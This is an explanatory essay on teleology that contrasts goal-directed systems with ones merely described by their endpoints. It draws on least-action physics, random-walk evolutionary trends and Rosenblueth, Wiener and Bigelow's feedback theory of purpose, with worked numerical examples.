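# Having a goal and merely having an endpoint: how to tell a goal-directed system from one described by where it ends up

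## What it means to say that a system has an end

Teleology is the description or explanation of something by the end it serves or moves towards. The philosopher Christian Wolff coined the word in 1728 from the Greek *telos*, an end or goal. People had reasoned this way since antiquity and still do, in science as well as in conversation. They say, for example, that bees huddle together to keep warm and that a heart beats to pump blood. One question in teleology is what a system (an animal, a machine, a process inside a cell) must be like to be goal-directed, when outside observers can see only that it tends to end up in a certain state.

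Four simple objects show where the difficulty lies.

- A homing torpedo carries a device that detects a ship, and it steers towards the ship until it strikes the hull or runs out of fuel.
- A marble that starts near the rim of a bowl rolls back and forth and comes to rest at the bottom.
- A clock takes its hands through the same positions every twelve hours.
- A thrown stone follows a curve through the air and lands.

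Anyone who knows the set-up can predict some state that each of these four objects will reach or pass through. Which of them has a goal? In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) answered for three of them. They held that the torpedo is intrinsically purposeful. The clock is not, they said, because its movement has no specific final condition to aim at, even though somebody designed it with a purpose and it runs in an orderly way. They excluded the thrown object because all the energy in its flight comes from the throw, and they looked for purpose only in things that supply the energy for their own output. The marble is the philosopher Ernest Nagel's example. He thought it should not count as goal-directed and needed an extra condition to exclude it, as Okasha (2022) recounts in *Goal Attributions in Biology*.

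Most people would probably go along with these answers. It is much harder to say what they rest on.

### Three things that "end" can mean

A sentence such as "the end of this process is *y*" can make any of three claims.

In the weakest sense, a system's end is the state *y* at which the process stops or settles. The stone's end, in this sense, is the patch of grass where it comes to lie. This description can be true whatever brought the stone there, and one observation is enough to establish it. In *Physics*, Aristotle objected to inferring a purpose from an endpoint alone. He called a poet absurd for writing that a man "has the end for the sake of which he was born" (presumably his death), since only the best last stage is an end in the richer sense.

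A speaker may instead mean that the process would still reach *y* if something disturbed it. That is a claim about runs that may never take place, so watching one undisturbed run does not settle it. Someone has to disturb the process, or understand how it works well enough to predict what a disturbance would do. Aristotle says that each natural process tends towards the same end "if there is no impediment", which leaves open whether it would still reach that end if something got in the way.

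The strongest claim is that the system works so as to get to *y*. This is roughly what people mean by a goal, and it is also the hardest claim to spell out, because "so as to" already contains the idea that needs explaining.

A system can fail to reach its goal, but not its endpoint, which is wherever it stops. A torpedo that runs out of fuel half a mile short of the ship stops in open water, yet few people would say that open water was its goal. Aristotle likewise says that a grammarian who makes a mistake in writing and a doctor who pours out the wrong dose were acting for a purpose but failed to achieve it. He also describes a stone that falls and strikes a man. It did not fall for the purpose of striking him, he writes, though it might have if an agent had made it fall. The stone could follow the same path in either case.

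### States, trajectories and disturbances

Of the three claims, the one about disturbances is the easiest to make exact, using terms from the mathematics of dynamical systems. Suppose the marble is in a bowl of honey so thick that it never overshoots and covers half of its remaining distance to the bottom every second. The *state* of the system is what one needs to know now to work out what comes next. Here that is just the marble's distance from the bottom, though in an ordinary bowl one would also need its velocity. If the marble starts 8 centimetres out, it is at 4 after one second, then at 2, then at 1. This sequence of states is its *trajectory*. The bottom is an *attractor*, a state or set of states towards which the system evolves. The starting points from which it does so, here every point inside the rim, make up the *basin of attraction*. A *perturbation* is a disturbance partway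 through, such as a finger pushing the marble from 2 centimetres back out to 6, after which it moves to 3, 1.5 and 0.75. If the finger pushes it over the rim, the marble drops onto the table, outside the basin, and does not come back.

Strictly, the marble in honey never arrives, because some distance always remains. The mathematical definition of a basin allows for this. *Attraction and Repulsion*, a set of lecture notes from Stony Brook University, defines the basin as the set of starting points whose trajectories eventually enter and stay inside every neighbourhood of the attractor, however small.

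The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby turned the push into a test in his textbook *An Introduction to Cybernetics*. Write *T* for the rule that takes the system from each state to the next, *a* for an equilibrium (a state that *T* leaves unchanged) and *D* for a displacement. The equilibrium is stable under *D* if and only if

lim (n → ∞) Tⁿ(D(a)) = a

In words, the test is to displace the system, let it follow its own laws, and see whether it comes back. For the marble in honey, T(x) = x/2 and a = 0. If the marble is pushed out to 8 centimetres, its distance from the bottom after n steps is 8/2ⁿ, which shrinks towards 0, so the bottom passes the test. Ashby's examples are a cube resting on one face, which drops back after a tilt of 5°; a cone standing on its point, which does not; and a billiard ball on a table, which stays where a push leaves it, a case he calls neutral equilibrium.

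The result depends on the choice of *D*. A pencil standing on its square-cut base may recover from a tilt of 1° and fall over at 5°, so Ashby insists that nobody can call a system stable without a definite set of displacements in mind.

The choice of state matters just as much. A gust of wind will not stop the stone from reaching the ground, but it will change where the stone lands. The Principia Cybernetica Web, an online reference work, distinguishes the stability of rest from the stability of an endlessly repeated motion. The swing of a clock's pendulum has the second kind, because it returns to its usual width after a nudge. But if someone moves the clock's hands ten minutes forward, they stay ten minutes fast, much like the billiard ball. For the torpedo, the state has to include the ship as well, because the ship can turn and no fixed point in the sea is an attractor. Rosenblueth and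 colleagues allowed for this by defining a goal as a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in time or in space, with another object or event.

Returning to a state may not be enough to make that state a goal. Ashby writes that goal-seeking behaviour is an example of behaviour that is stable around an equilibrium, but it doesn't follow that all stable behaviour is goal-seeking. His next example is burning petrol, which returns to being fully alight after a disturbance has left it half-lit.

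### The worry about backward causation

Scientists have long distrusted the claim that something works so as to reach an end, mainly because it seems to let a later event cause an earlier one. Suppose the torpedo turns left at noon and hits the ship at five past. If the hit explains the turn, then an event that had not happened yet seems to have moved the rudder, which is impossible. Nagel, whom Ernst von Glasersfeld quotes in *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* (1990), called the belief that future events are "active agents in their own realization" a kind of superstition.

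The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996) sets out the biologist Ernst Mayr's list of complaints about teleology. Critics suspect that teleology posits a special life-force, requires backward causation, conflicts with mechanistic explanation for both of those reasons, and attributes minds to things that have none. The philosopher André Ariew explains that the contributors to one anthology on biology and psychology wrote of "functional explanation" because readers take "teleological explanation" to imply backward causation or vital forces.

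A good reply to the worry about time is that a teleological explanation does not require the end ever to come about, as Tugby points out in *Teleology* (2024). A knife can have the function of cutting even if nobody ever cuts anything with it, and a cut that never happens causes nothing. The same reasoning applies to the torpedo. Suppose that it turns left at noon and its motor fails four minutes later, so it never hits the ship. The turn has the same explanation as it would have had if the torpedo had hit, so the hit cannot be what explains it. Whatever does explain the turn was presumably there at noon in both cases.

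Human action seems to fit this pattern. Von Glasersfeld gives the example of somebody who jogs for the sake of health. Before the run begins, the jogger already believes from past experience that jogging improves health, and this belief causes the jogging, rather than the future health itself. Rosenblueth and colleagues wanted a similar account of machines that did not depend on beliefs. They thought scientists had rightly rejected causes that come after their effects, but had unfortunately discarded purpose too. They proposed to bring purpose back as negative feedback, the control of an object by the difference between its present state and the goal.

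Tugby accepts that his reply leaves hard questions about goal-directedness open. If the knife never cuts and the torpedo never hits, some fact about each as it is now must make cutting or hitting its end. The jogger's beliefs could provide such a fact, but the torpedo appears to have only a sensor, some wiring and a rudder.

Philosophers have disagreed since antiquity about whether a system's end lies inside or outside it. In Plato's *Timaeus*, a divine craftsman makes the world and the living things in it, and their ends come from outside them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, for Aristotle, a developing organism contains both its end and the principle that starts its development. Aristotle writes that if the art of shipbuilding were in the wood, the wood would produce ships by nature.

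The modern contrast between extrinsic and intrinsic goals began here. *Intrinsic goal-directedness* means having a goal because of how the system itself works, and not only because an observer describes it or uses it that way. Rosenblueth and colleagues used a gun to illustrate the distinction. People use guns for definite purposes, but reaching a target is not intrinsic to what a gun does, since people can also fire one at random. The torpedo had designers and users too, so the claim that its goal is intrinsic needs some defense.

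### Goals and functions

Okasha remarks that it makes sense to ask what a stag's antlers are for, meaning their function, but not what their goal is. Following Mayr, he explains that antlers are a structure and do not themselves move or unfold towards anything. Goals belong to behaviours and processes, or to the animal that behaves. One can say that reaching a warmer climate is the goal of a swallow's migration, or that it is the swallow's goal in flying south. Among the four objects, the clock is most like the antlers. Its function is to show the time, and if Rosenblueth and colleagues are right, it has no goal.

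When a behaviour has both a function and a goal, the two are often the same. Attracting mates, for example, is both the function and the goal of a bird's courtship dance. But they can differ, as in an example Okasha takes from the philosopher Larry Wright, who wrote in 1973 about freshwater plankton that change their depth during the day. According to Wright, their goal is to keep the light around them roughly constant, which an experimenter can confirm with artificial lamps, while the function of the movement is to maintain their oxygen supply, which varies with the sunlight. Okasha thinks Wright had the biology slightly wrong and that the benefit is more likely to be escape from predators, but he accepts the distinction. On either account, the plankton respond to light but benefit from something else that varies with it.

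The lamps serve the same purpose here as the finger in the bowl. They change the light but not the oxygen or the predators, and if Wright is correct about the goal, the plankton should move with the light. Knowing which traits helped which ancestors survive would not be enough to predict that.

Tugby argues that functions depend on goals. On his account, a part has a function when it contributes to a goal of its system, as the metal strip in a thermostat does by gauging the temperature. If he is right, explaining goals in terms of functions is circular, and goals need an account of their own.

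Such an account has to say what else, if anything, must be true of a system for a state to be its goal, besides that the system reaches that state or would return to it after a disturbance. Okasha questions whether there is an objective answer. Mayr and Nagel disagreed about the analysis, but both assumed that they could mostly tell goal-directed things from the rest and that the difference exists in nature. People may instead project the difference onto nature, either by mistake or because it is a useful way to think. In that case, the torpedo and the marble would differ mainly in how much anyone gains by describing them as having goals.

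## Processes that can be described by their final state or direction

An *endpoint description* is a true statement of where a process ends or which way it tends. People can give one for almost anything, including things that nobody thinks of as having goals. Nagel used this fact to argue against the claim that biology needs a special, teleological kind of explanation. *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures Teleology Revisited* (Suppes, 2012) recounts one of his arguments, that physicists can put even classical mechanics, the physics of stones and planets, into teleological language. They can do this with extremal principles, which identify a system's actual path as the one that makes some quantity as small or as large as possible.

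### The path of least action

The best-known extremal principle is the principle of least action. Suppose a particle of mass *m* has no forces acting on it, and is at x = 0 at time 0 and at x = 1 at time 1. By Newton's laws its velocity is constant, so x = t throughout. The principle of least action gives the same answer by comparing every conceivable path between those two points. The *action* of a path is the kinetic energy minus the potential energy, integrated over time, and the particle takes the path with the least action.

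Here the potential energy is zero, so only the kinetic energy, mv²/2, counts. One family of paths to compare is

x(t) = t + a·sin(πt)

The sine is zero at both t = 0 and t = 1, so every path in the family starts and ends in the right place, and *a* sets how far it strays in between. The velocity is 1 + aπ·cos(πt). Its square has three terms, which average 1, 0 and a²π²/2 over the unit of time, so the action is

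S = (m/2)(1 + a²π²/2)

The action is least when a = 0, which is Newton's straight line. A path with a = 0.1 has about 5% more action, and one with a = 0.5 has more than twice as much. The physicist Richard Feynman gave a more general argument in *A special lecture* (1963). Someone who must drive from home to school in a given time can speed and brake, or drive steadily, but the average speed is the same either way. The average of the squared speed is lowest when the speed is constant, so any other way of driving has more action.

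If something doubles the particle's velocity halfway, at x = 0.5, the particle covers a whole unit of distance in the remaining half unit of time and arrives at 1.5. Nothing brings it back to 1, although the least-action description makes it sound as if the particle is aiming for that point. The second half of the path is still a path of least action, but between 0.5 and 1.5.

The endpoint was an input to the description. Feynman stresses that the method means nothing unless all the paths under comparison begin and end at the same two points, at the same two times. One can also see this in the general solution for a free particle, which *Facets of Gravity* (2026) writes as

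q(t) = (q_B − q_A)(t − t_A)/(t_B − t_A) + q_A

The principle of least action takes the final position q_B as given. If we leave q_B open and compare all the straight paths x = bt, the action is mb²/2, which is least when b = 0. So a particle whose goal was low action would not move.

The same motion also has a description that does not mention the end. Feynman derives it by adding a small deviation η(t) to the true path, with η zero at both ends. If the true path has the least action, a tiny deviation must leave the action unchanged to first order. With V for the potential energy, that first-order change works out as

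δS = ∫ (−m·d²x/dt² − dV/dx)·η dt

This has to be zero whatever η is, so the bracket has to be zero at every moment, which is Newton's law that force equals mass times acceleration. Feynman also explains why a rule about whole paths should reduce to a rule about moments. If the whole path has the least action, so does every piece of it, because otherwise changing that piece would lower the action of the whole. In a very short piece, only the slope of the potential energy matters, and that slope gives the force at that point. From there one can work forwards. Butterfield (2004) notes in *Between Laws and Models* that the initial positions and velocities are enough to fix the solution, at least locally and under conditions that hold in very many mechanical problems.

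Some minimum principles don't need a final state. *On the Mathematical Analysis and Physical Implications of the Principle of Minimum Pressure Gradient* (2026) contrasts least action with Gauss's principle of least constraint, which uses only a system's present position and velocity to determine how it will change. So the final state in least action seems to come from how the law is written rather than from the motion.

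### Whether least action is teleological

People took this kind of law as evidence of purpose long before anyone wrote it in its modern form. In 1662 Pierre de Fermat showed that light takes the path of least time between two points, which let him derive how it bends on entering water. Glick (2023), in *The principle of least action and teleological explanation in physics*, borrows Feynman's comparison of light to a lifeguard, who runs along the beach for a while before swimming out because running is faster than swimming. Leibniz thought Fermat's explanation better than Descartes's, which relied on an analogy with colliding balls. As Stern (2010) describes in *Cognitive Constructivism and the Epistemic Significance of Sharp Statistical Hypotheses in Natural Sciences*, Leibniz held that every fact has one explanation through efficient causes (what brings it about) and another through final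 causes (what it is for).

In the 1740s, Pierre Maupertuis defined action as mass times velocity times distance, summed along the path. He called it "the true expense of Nature" and held that nature uses as little of it as possible. Leonhard Euler supported him. Veldman (2023), in *Mathematizing Metaphysics*, argues that the theory failed more because of its own mathematics than because of any general philosophical objection to final causes.

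If action were something that nature used up, its zero and its sign should be meaningful. Euler found that the sign is insignificant and that the absolute level may be arbitrary. The same integral can also be rewritten as a sum over time of mv², a quantity that Leibniz thought nature conserves, so critics asked whether nature was minimizing action or keeping it constant. Nor is the action always least, since light that travels between two points by way of a concave mirror can follow a path with more action than neighbouring paths. Maupertuis also needed separate versions of his principle for light, for collisions and for bodies at rest.

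Veldman doesn't think the mirror alone was decisive. A defender could have replied that nature only tends towards least action, and that a system at a maximum will leave it when disturbed. But because defenders needed this reply in some cases and a new formulation in others, the principle no longer looked like a single purpose throughout nature. In modern physics the action need only be *stationary*, meaning that small changes to the path leave it unchanged to first order. This can be true at a maximum as well as a minimum.

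Later writers have disagreed about how significant the principle of least action is. Lagrange regarded it as a "simple and general result of the laws of mechanics". Yourgrau and Mandelstam wrote in 1968 that the choice between the two formulations is a matter of convenience, and dismissed anything deeper as "metaphysical daydreams". Max Planck ranked the principle much higher, partly because it remained valid under the theory of relativity when many other theorems did not. The disagreement continues because, as *Metaphysics of the Principle of Least Action* (2015) puts it, it is "as if" the final state determines the path that leads to it.

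The philosopher Yemima Ben-Menahem argues that quantum theory removes this appearance. In Feynman's version, every possible path to a point contributes to the probability of arriving there. Contributions from paths with very different actions cancel out, leaving those from paths near the one with stationary action. A large object therefore seems to select that path, although no selection takes place. Glick doubts that this settles the matter. He points out that the cancelling paths are not ripples in ordinary space, so the explanation is not obviously causal, and that a principle can be explanatory even if physicists can derive it from another.

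Glick nevertheless doubts that least action is teleological in the familiar sense, because the explanation takes both ends of the path as premises. It explains why light took a particular path, given that it went from A to B, but not why it went to B. If anything here is a goal, it is the stationary action, which is a feature of the whole history and not a later state of the system. He prefers to class the principle with conservation laws, as a constraint on what can happen. Gondran and Gondran (2012), in *The Principle of Least Action as Interpreted by Nature and by the Observer*, reach a similar conclusion by distinguishing two actions that solve the same equation from different initial conditions. They assign the one that involves final causes to an observer who reconstructs the particle's path afterwards. In their view, the other, which involves no final causes, seems to be the one at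 work in nature.

Glick's point about premises is probably the most useful for separating goals from endpoints, because it does not depend on any particular interpretation of quantum theory. Doubling the particle's velocity shows the same thing.

### Direction without drive

Other processes have a direction but no set place or time at which they must finish. The entropy of an isolated system, one that exchanges neither energy nor matter with its surroundings, almost never falls noticeably. This is because far more of the system's possible microscopic arrangements have high entropy than low, so no preference for disorder is needed to explain it.

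The state of a box of 100 gas molecules can be described by how many are in the left half. Only one arrangement puts all 100 on the left, while about 10²⁹ arrangements split them evenly. The entropy of a state is proportional to the logarithm of its number of arrangements, so it is highest for the even split. In a simple model by the physicists Paul and Tatiana Ehrenfest, one molecule, chosen at random, crosses to the other half at each step. When 80 are on the left, the next to cross has an 80% chance of coming from the left, because 80% of the molecules are there. The count drifts towards 50 and then fluctuates around it, staying between 40 and 60 about 96% of the time. No molecule responds to the count or has a built-in bias towards one side. Mayr called processes like this, which reach an end through physical law alone, "teleomatic".

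If someone pushes the molecules back into the left half, they spread out again. The even split therefore passes Ashby's displacement test, apart from some fluctuation, if the state is defined as the number of molecules in each half. If the state is defined as the position and velocity of every molecule, the gas has no particular arrangement that it returns to.

A direction can arise with even less than this. Imagine a walker who starts at a wall and tosses a coin before each step to decide whether to go towards the wall or away from it. At the wall itself, the only possible step is away. After *n* steps the walker's average distance from the wall is roughly

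√(2n/π)

which is about 8 after 100 steps and 16 after 400. Away from the wall, no step is biased. Among a crowd of such walkers, the ones stepping outwards balance the ones stepping inwards, except at the wall, so each step raises the average distance by exactly the share of walkers who are at the wall at the time. After two steps, for example, half of them are back there, and the third step raises the average from 1 to 1.5. If someone carries a walker from 8 steps out to 20, the walker just carries on from 20.

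The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould described a random walk in his 1996 book *Full House*. A drunkard staggers along a pavement between the wall of a bar and the gutter, and always ends up in the gutter, although he never aims for it. Gould thought the rise of complexity in the history of life had a similar explanation. Life began about as simple as living things can be, so its descendants had more room to become complex than to become simpler.

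Biologists distinguish *driven* evolutionary trends, in which the forces on lineages mostly act the same way, from *passive* ones, in which they act in more than one direction. This is Daniel McShea's 1994 definition, as set out in the introductory article *Evolutionary Trends*. Turner (2013), in *Contingency and the Explanation of Macroevolutionary Trends*, attributes passive trends to a random walk and driven ones to a directional bias.

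The average can rise in both passive and driven trends, so biologists need other evidence to tell them apart. One clue is the minimum size or complexity, which stays near the lower bound in a passive trend while the largest species get larger. In a driven trend, the minimum rises too. Another test compares ancestors with their descendants. *Evolutionary Trends* explains that the ancestor must not be too close to the lower bound, since the descendants of a very simple species will probably be more complex than it was under either hypothesis. In the walk, this means watching the walkers who are ten steps out and ignoring those at the wall.

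Whether a trend is driven or passive can depend on the scale. A trend can be driven across a whole group of species but passive within each lineage. *Evolutionary Trends* also illustrates the reverse, where lineages have strong trends in opposite directions and the group only spreads out. Because a trend can be partly driven and partly passive, *Quantifying Passive and Driven Large-Scale Evolutionary Trends* (Wang, 2001) presents a way to divide an observed trend into those two portions. It applies the method to the body size of fossil rodents and the muscle geometry of brachiopods, a group of shelled sea animals.

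Even a fully driven trend need not have a goal. Suppose the coin is biased so that the walker steps outwards 60% of the time. Far from the wall, the walker now gains an average of 0.2 steps per toss. If somebody carries the walker 15 steps back towards the wall, it still gains an average of 0.2 steps per toss and does not speed up to make up the lost ground.

### An objective for every trajectory

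Physicists can at least write down the rule for calculating the action before they know which path a particle will take. If we don't require an objective to be specified before the outcome is known, we can find one for anything.

Let x\* be any trajectory, however erratic, such as that of a leaf in a gale, and let *U* be a function that equals 1 for x\* and 0 for every other trajectory. Then x\* is the only trajectory that maximises *U*. The same is true if *U* is a smoother function, such as minus the squared distance from x\* added up over time.

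The wiki page *Defining optimization* discusses this problem. It comes from agent foundations, a field that looks for mathematical definitions of terms such as "agent" and "optimization", partly because of concerns about powerful AI. The page compares the argument to the claim that any sequence of choices maximises some utility function. According to the page, the argument is not a serious threat to a definition of optimization, but a good definition should clarify what is wrong with it.

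One problem is that we have to know x\* before we can write down *U*, so we can't use *U* to predict anything. If the wind changes, we have to write a new function. We might therefore require a single function, chosen in advance, that applies to every starting point and after every disturbance.

This is still too weak. Let *U* equal 1 if every step of a trajectory obeys the system's own laws, and 0 otherwise. Anyone who knows the laws can write this function in advance, and it covers every starting point, including the new one that a push creates. But every system obeys its own laws, so every system maximises such a function.

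This trick no longer works if we also require the function to depend only on the system's current state, not on how it got there. The free particle then has no interesting objective. If it starts at 0 with velocity *v*, it is at *x* = *v* after one unit of time, and *v* could be anything. A function of the final position that is maximized in all of these runs must have the same value everywhere, so it favours no position over any other.

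The marble in honey does better. Let the function be −x², where x is the marble's distance from the bottom in centimetres. If the marble starts 8 centimetres out, the function's successive values are −64, −16, −4 and −1. If a push then moves it out to 6 centimetres, the next values are −36, −9 and −2.25. The same function climbs towards the same maximum wherever the marble starts inside the rim, and after any push that keeps it inside. This claim is informative because it could have been false, as it is for a billiard ball on a flat table. The action meets the first requirement because it can be calculated for any run, but it fails the second because it assigns values to whole paths between given ends and does not rank one end above another.

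### Where a path stops and what draws it back

The free particle passes through x = 1 without slowing, and that position counts as the end only because the observer stopped timing there. The thrown stone does stop, but if a gust had pushed it off course, nothing would have brought it back to the same patch of grass. Each of these ends is a terminus, the last state of one particular run, whereas an attractor is where many runs end, including disturbed ones.

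The principle of least action does little to explain attractors. Feynman points out that it covers only conservative systems, which have no friction. Without friction, a marble in a bowl would roll back and forth forever instead of settling at the bottom. Feynman adds that friction appears only because physicists leave out microscopic detail.

A single undisturbed run may not reveal which kind of end a process has. Suppose a second marble slides across a flat, sticky table where the resistance is proportional to its speed. Its distance from its stopping point shrinks by the same fraction every second. With the right stickiness and initial push, it will be 8 centimetres from a pencil mark, then 4, then 2, then 1, exactly like the marble in the bowl of honey.

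Suppose we now move each marble from 2 centimetres back out to 6, without changing the speed of the one on the table. The marble in the bowl still returns to the bottom, because the slope pushes it that way from wherever it is. The marble on the table has only enough speed left to travel 2 centimetres, so it goes to 5, 4.5 and 4.25 and stops 4 centimetres short of the mark. The table's resistance depends on the marble's speed, not on where the mark is.

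Gould's gutter is like the bowl in this respect, because if someone drags the drunkard back to the wall of the bar, he will still eventually fall into the gutter. A system can therefore return to its course after a push even when no single step is biased towards the end state. *Defining optimization* accepts that attractors count as optimizers, though boring ones.

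## Purpose as control by error: Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow

The slope of the bowl brings the marble back to the bottom. A homing torpedo knocked off course by a wave also comes back, but by detecting the ship and turning its rudder. Rosenblueth and colleagues thought that purposeful machines and animals shared this kind of control.

Their proposal grew out of weapons research. Wiener, a mathematician, and Bigelow, an engineer, spent part of the Second World War trying to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. According to Pickering in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the project did not succeed, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as closing the gap between a present state and an intended one. Rosenblueth was a physiologist who had studied how living bodies regulate themselves.

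Engineers had used negative feedback long before 1943. *The Engineering of Purpose* describes the governor that James Watt invented for steam engines in 1788, in which two metal balls spin around a shaft. If the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and reduce the flow of steam. If it slows down, they drop and increase the flow. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow's new step was to apply the same analysis to torpedoes, cats and people.

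### Four ways to divide behaviour

Rosenblueth and colleagues proposed to study objects only through their input and output. An object's output is any change it produces in its surroundings, and its input is any outside event that changes it. They left the object's materials and internal organisation to a separate kind of study, which they called functional. They defined behaviour as any change of an object with respect to its surroundings, admitted that this was too broad to be useful without subdivision, and divided it in four steps.

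The first division is between active and passive behaviour. An object behaves actively if it is the source of the energy in its output. It may have stored that energy earlier, as long as the present input does not directly power the output. A thrown stone is passive because its energy comes from the throw. A soaring bird is also passive, because it controls energy that remains outside it throughout.

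They then divided active behaviour into purposeful and random. Behaviour is purposeful if someone can interpret it as directed towards a goal, which they defined as a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation with something else. They gave the roulette wheel as an example of a machine designed to have no purpose.

Purposeful behaviour may or may not involve feedback. Engineers use "feedback" for any arrangement that returns some of a machine's output to it as input, including positive feedback, which adds to the original signal. The paper uses the word only for negative feedback, or control by error. A snake strikes at a frog without feedback, because the strike is over before nerve impulses could travel from the eye to the brain and on to the muscles. A machine set to hit a lamp also acts without feedback if it cannot detect light. The paper calls purposeful behaviour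 "teleological" only when it involves feedback.

The last division separates predictive feedback behaviour from the rest. An amoeba follows the source it reacts to, whereas a cat runs towards where the mouse is going to be. The cat's prediction is first-order because it only has to anticipate the mouse's path. Throwing a stone at a moving target takes second-order prediction, because the thrower has to anticipate the paths of both the stone and the target, and shooting with a bow takes a still higher order. Prediction also depends on the senses. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow argued that a bloodhound on a trail does not predict, because its nose gives it information about space but not about time. They speculated that the nervous systems of rats and dogs rule out third- or fourth-order predictions, and that this might be one of the discontinuities between humans and other mammals.

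Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow wrote that each of these divisions arbitrarily picks out one interesting feature and leaves a shapeless remainder, and that one could equally well sort behaviour by whether output is proportional to input. They chose these divisions because the same ones apply to machines and organisms. They thought the broad classes of behaviour were the same in both, despite the great differences in what machines and organisms are made of.

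### The clock, the gun and the torpedo

A wound clock presumably passes the first test, since it runs on energy stored in its spring. It fails the second because its hands reach twelve and then move on to one minute past, and nothing in the clock's behaviour marks either position as the end.

The gun is a more difficult case. A bullet that hits its target reaches a definite spatial relation to another object, and its energy comes from the gun's own powder. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow point out that a gun can be fired at random, but this is not enough to exclude it, because a crew can launch a torpedo at random too. If the target moves ten metres to the left after the shot, the bullet still goes to where the target was, whereas a torpedo turns left to follow a ship that does the same. The bullet's aim comes entirely from the person who fired the gun, while the torpedo keeps correcting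 its own course towards the ship. This is probably the best way to understand the claim that some machines are "intrinsically purposeful".

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow described their own definition of purpose as vague, so they also had to explain why scientists should keep the concept. They appealed to voluntary action. When people decide to drink from a glass of water, they choose to bring the glass to the mouth, not which muscles to contract or in what order. The three considered the purpose of such an act to be a physiological fact, not an arbitrary interpretation. They thought physiologists had made so little progress in explaining voluntary movement because an experimenter who stimulates the motor regions of the brain can set off the outgoing signals to the muscles, but not a purpose.

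### The loop in one dimension

The paper contains no equations, but a simple one shows how control by error works and how it can fail. Suppose a machine moves along a line towards a fixed goal. Its error *e* is its distance from the goal, positive on one side and negative on the other. At each step the machine measures its error and makes a move that removes a fraction *k* of it. The new error is

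eₙ₊₁ = eₙ − k·eₙ = (1 − k)·eₙ

so after *n* steps the machine has multiplied its starting error by (1 − k)ⁿ. The table shows what happens from a starting error of 10.

| k | Successive errors | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25 | approaches from one side |
| 1 | 10, 0, 0, 0 | arrives in one step |
| 1.5 | 10, −5, 2.5, −1.25 | overshoots but closes in |
| 2 | 10, −10, 10, −10 | swings forever |
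| 2.2 | 10, −12, 14.4, −17.28 | swings wider each time |
| −0.2 | 10, 12, 14.4, 17.28 | runs away on one side |

The error shrinks only if 1 − *k* is between −1 and 1, so *k* must be between 0 and 2. If *k* is negative, the machine moves away from the goal. This is positive feedback, which *The Engineering of Purpose* illustrates with the howl of a microphone too close to its loudspeaker.

When *k* is 2.2, every move is in the right direction but much too large. The errors grow exactly as fast as when *k* is −0.2 and every move is in the wrong direction. Rosenblueth and colleagues similarly wrote that feedback without enough damping becomes positive at certain frequencies of oscillation. They described a machine that chases a moving light and overshoots badly, then receives an even stronger stimulus that turns it back the other way. If it overshoots again, the swings grow until it misses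 the light altogether.

They compared this machine to patients with disease of the cerebellum, a part of the brain. At rest, such a patient shows no obvious problem with movement. But when the patient carries a glass of water from a table to the mouth, the hand swings from side to side, and the swings get larger as the glass gets closer, until the water spills. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow suggested that the main function of the cerebellum is to control the feedback mechanisms in purposeful movement.

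Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, retells Wiener's account of how they arrived at this. Wiener and Bigelow had noticed that feedback machines can overshoot, and Wiener asked Rosenblueth whether any illness made a patient's hand swing uncontrollably when trying to pick up a pencil. Rosenblueth answered at once that physicians knew of one and called it purpose tremor. Engineering had led them to ask about a symptom that physicians already knew, which is some evidence that the comparison is useful. It is weaker evidence for their claim about the cerebellum, since growing swings show that something is wrong with the control of the hand but not which part of the brain normally prevents them.

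Late information can cause the same problem as excessive corrections. When *k* is 1.2 and the machine always knows its present error, the errors are 10, −2, 0.4 and −0.08, which is very good control. Suppose instead that each move responds to the error one step earlier:

eₙ₊₁ = eₙ − k·eₙ₋₁

If the error has been 10 for two steps in a row, it next becomes −2, then −14, −11.6, 5.2 and 19.12. With this delay, the errors die away only if *k* is between 0 and 1. A slow nervous system therefore has to make gentler corrections, or complete the movement without any, as the snake does.

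The same equation also shows the benefit of prediction. Suppose the goal moves 1 unit further away at every step while the machine removes half of its present error. The errors are then 10, 6, 4, 3 and 2.5, and they level off at 2. In general, the machine ends up v/k behind the goal, where *v* is how far the goal moves per step. If the machine also predicts the goal's next move and adds it to its own, the errors again fall to 5, 2.5 and 1.25. The cat does something like this when it heads for where the mouse will be.

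No later state affects an earlier one in these calculations. Each move depends on an existing error and changes the error that the machine measures next. *The Engineering of Purpose* credits the 1943 paper with answering the worry about backward causation in this way, by holding that present causes have present effects but act in a circle.

The paper is less clear about causes. It describes purpose as "quite independent of causality, initial or final", which Nahas finds very odd. He considers three readings. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow may have been contrasting circular causes with one-way causes, or they may have meant that talk of purpose describes behaviour without explaining it. He thinks they most likely regarded backward causation as a confusion between two methods, the functional study of an object's insides, where they thought causes belonged, and the study of its behaviour, where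 they thought purposes belonged. This reading fits the paper's final sentence best, but if purpose has nothing to do with causes, then the loop, which is a causal arrangement, can't explain the torpedo's turn.

### Can purpose be intrinsic if only behaviour counts?

The marble in honey halves its distance from the bottom every second, going from 10 centimetres to 5, 2.5 and 1.25. A machine with *k* = 0.5 has the same sequence of errors, but nothing in the bowl measures an error. A record of positions alone therefore cannot show that a system is controlling anything.

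This is awkward for a paper that sets aside internal structure yet describes some machines as intrinsically purposeful. Nahas stresses that Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow kept to their method throughout the classification, so that an observer identifies even negative feedback from inputs and outputs. There is good reason to define it this way because, as a later paper by Rosenblueth and Wiener that Nahas quotes points out, different physical structures can produce the same output from the same input. One torpedo might steer by sound and another by magnetism, and a definition in terms of particular parts would treat them as unrelated cases.

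But an observer can run experiments as well as record positions, for example by leaving the ship where it is and playing the sound of its engines from a raft 100 metres away. If the torpedo turns towards the raft, the observer learns that the sound guides it, without having to open the torpedo. The tension is smaller if "intrinsic" means only that the torpedo responds to the ship without help from a crew.

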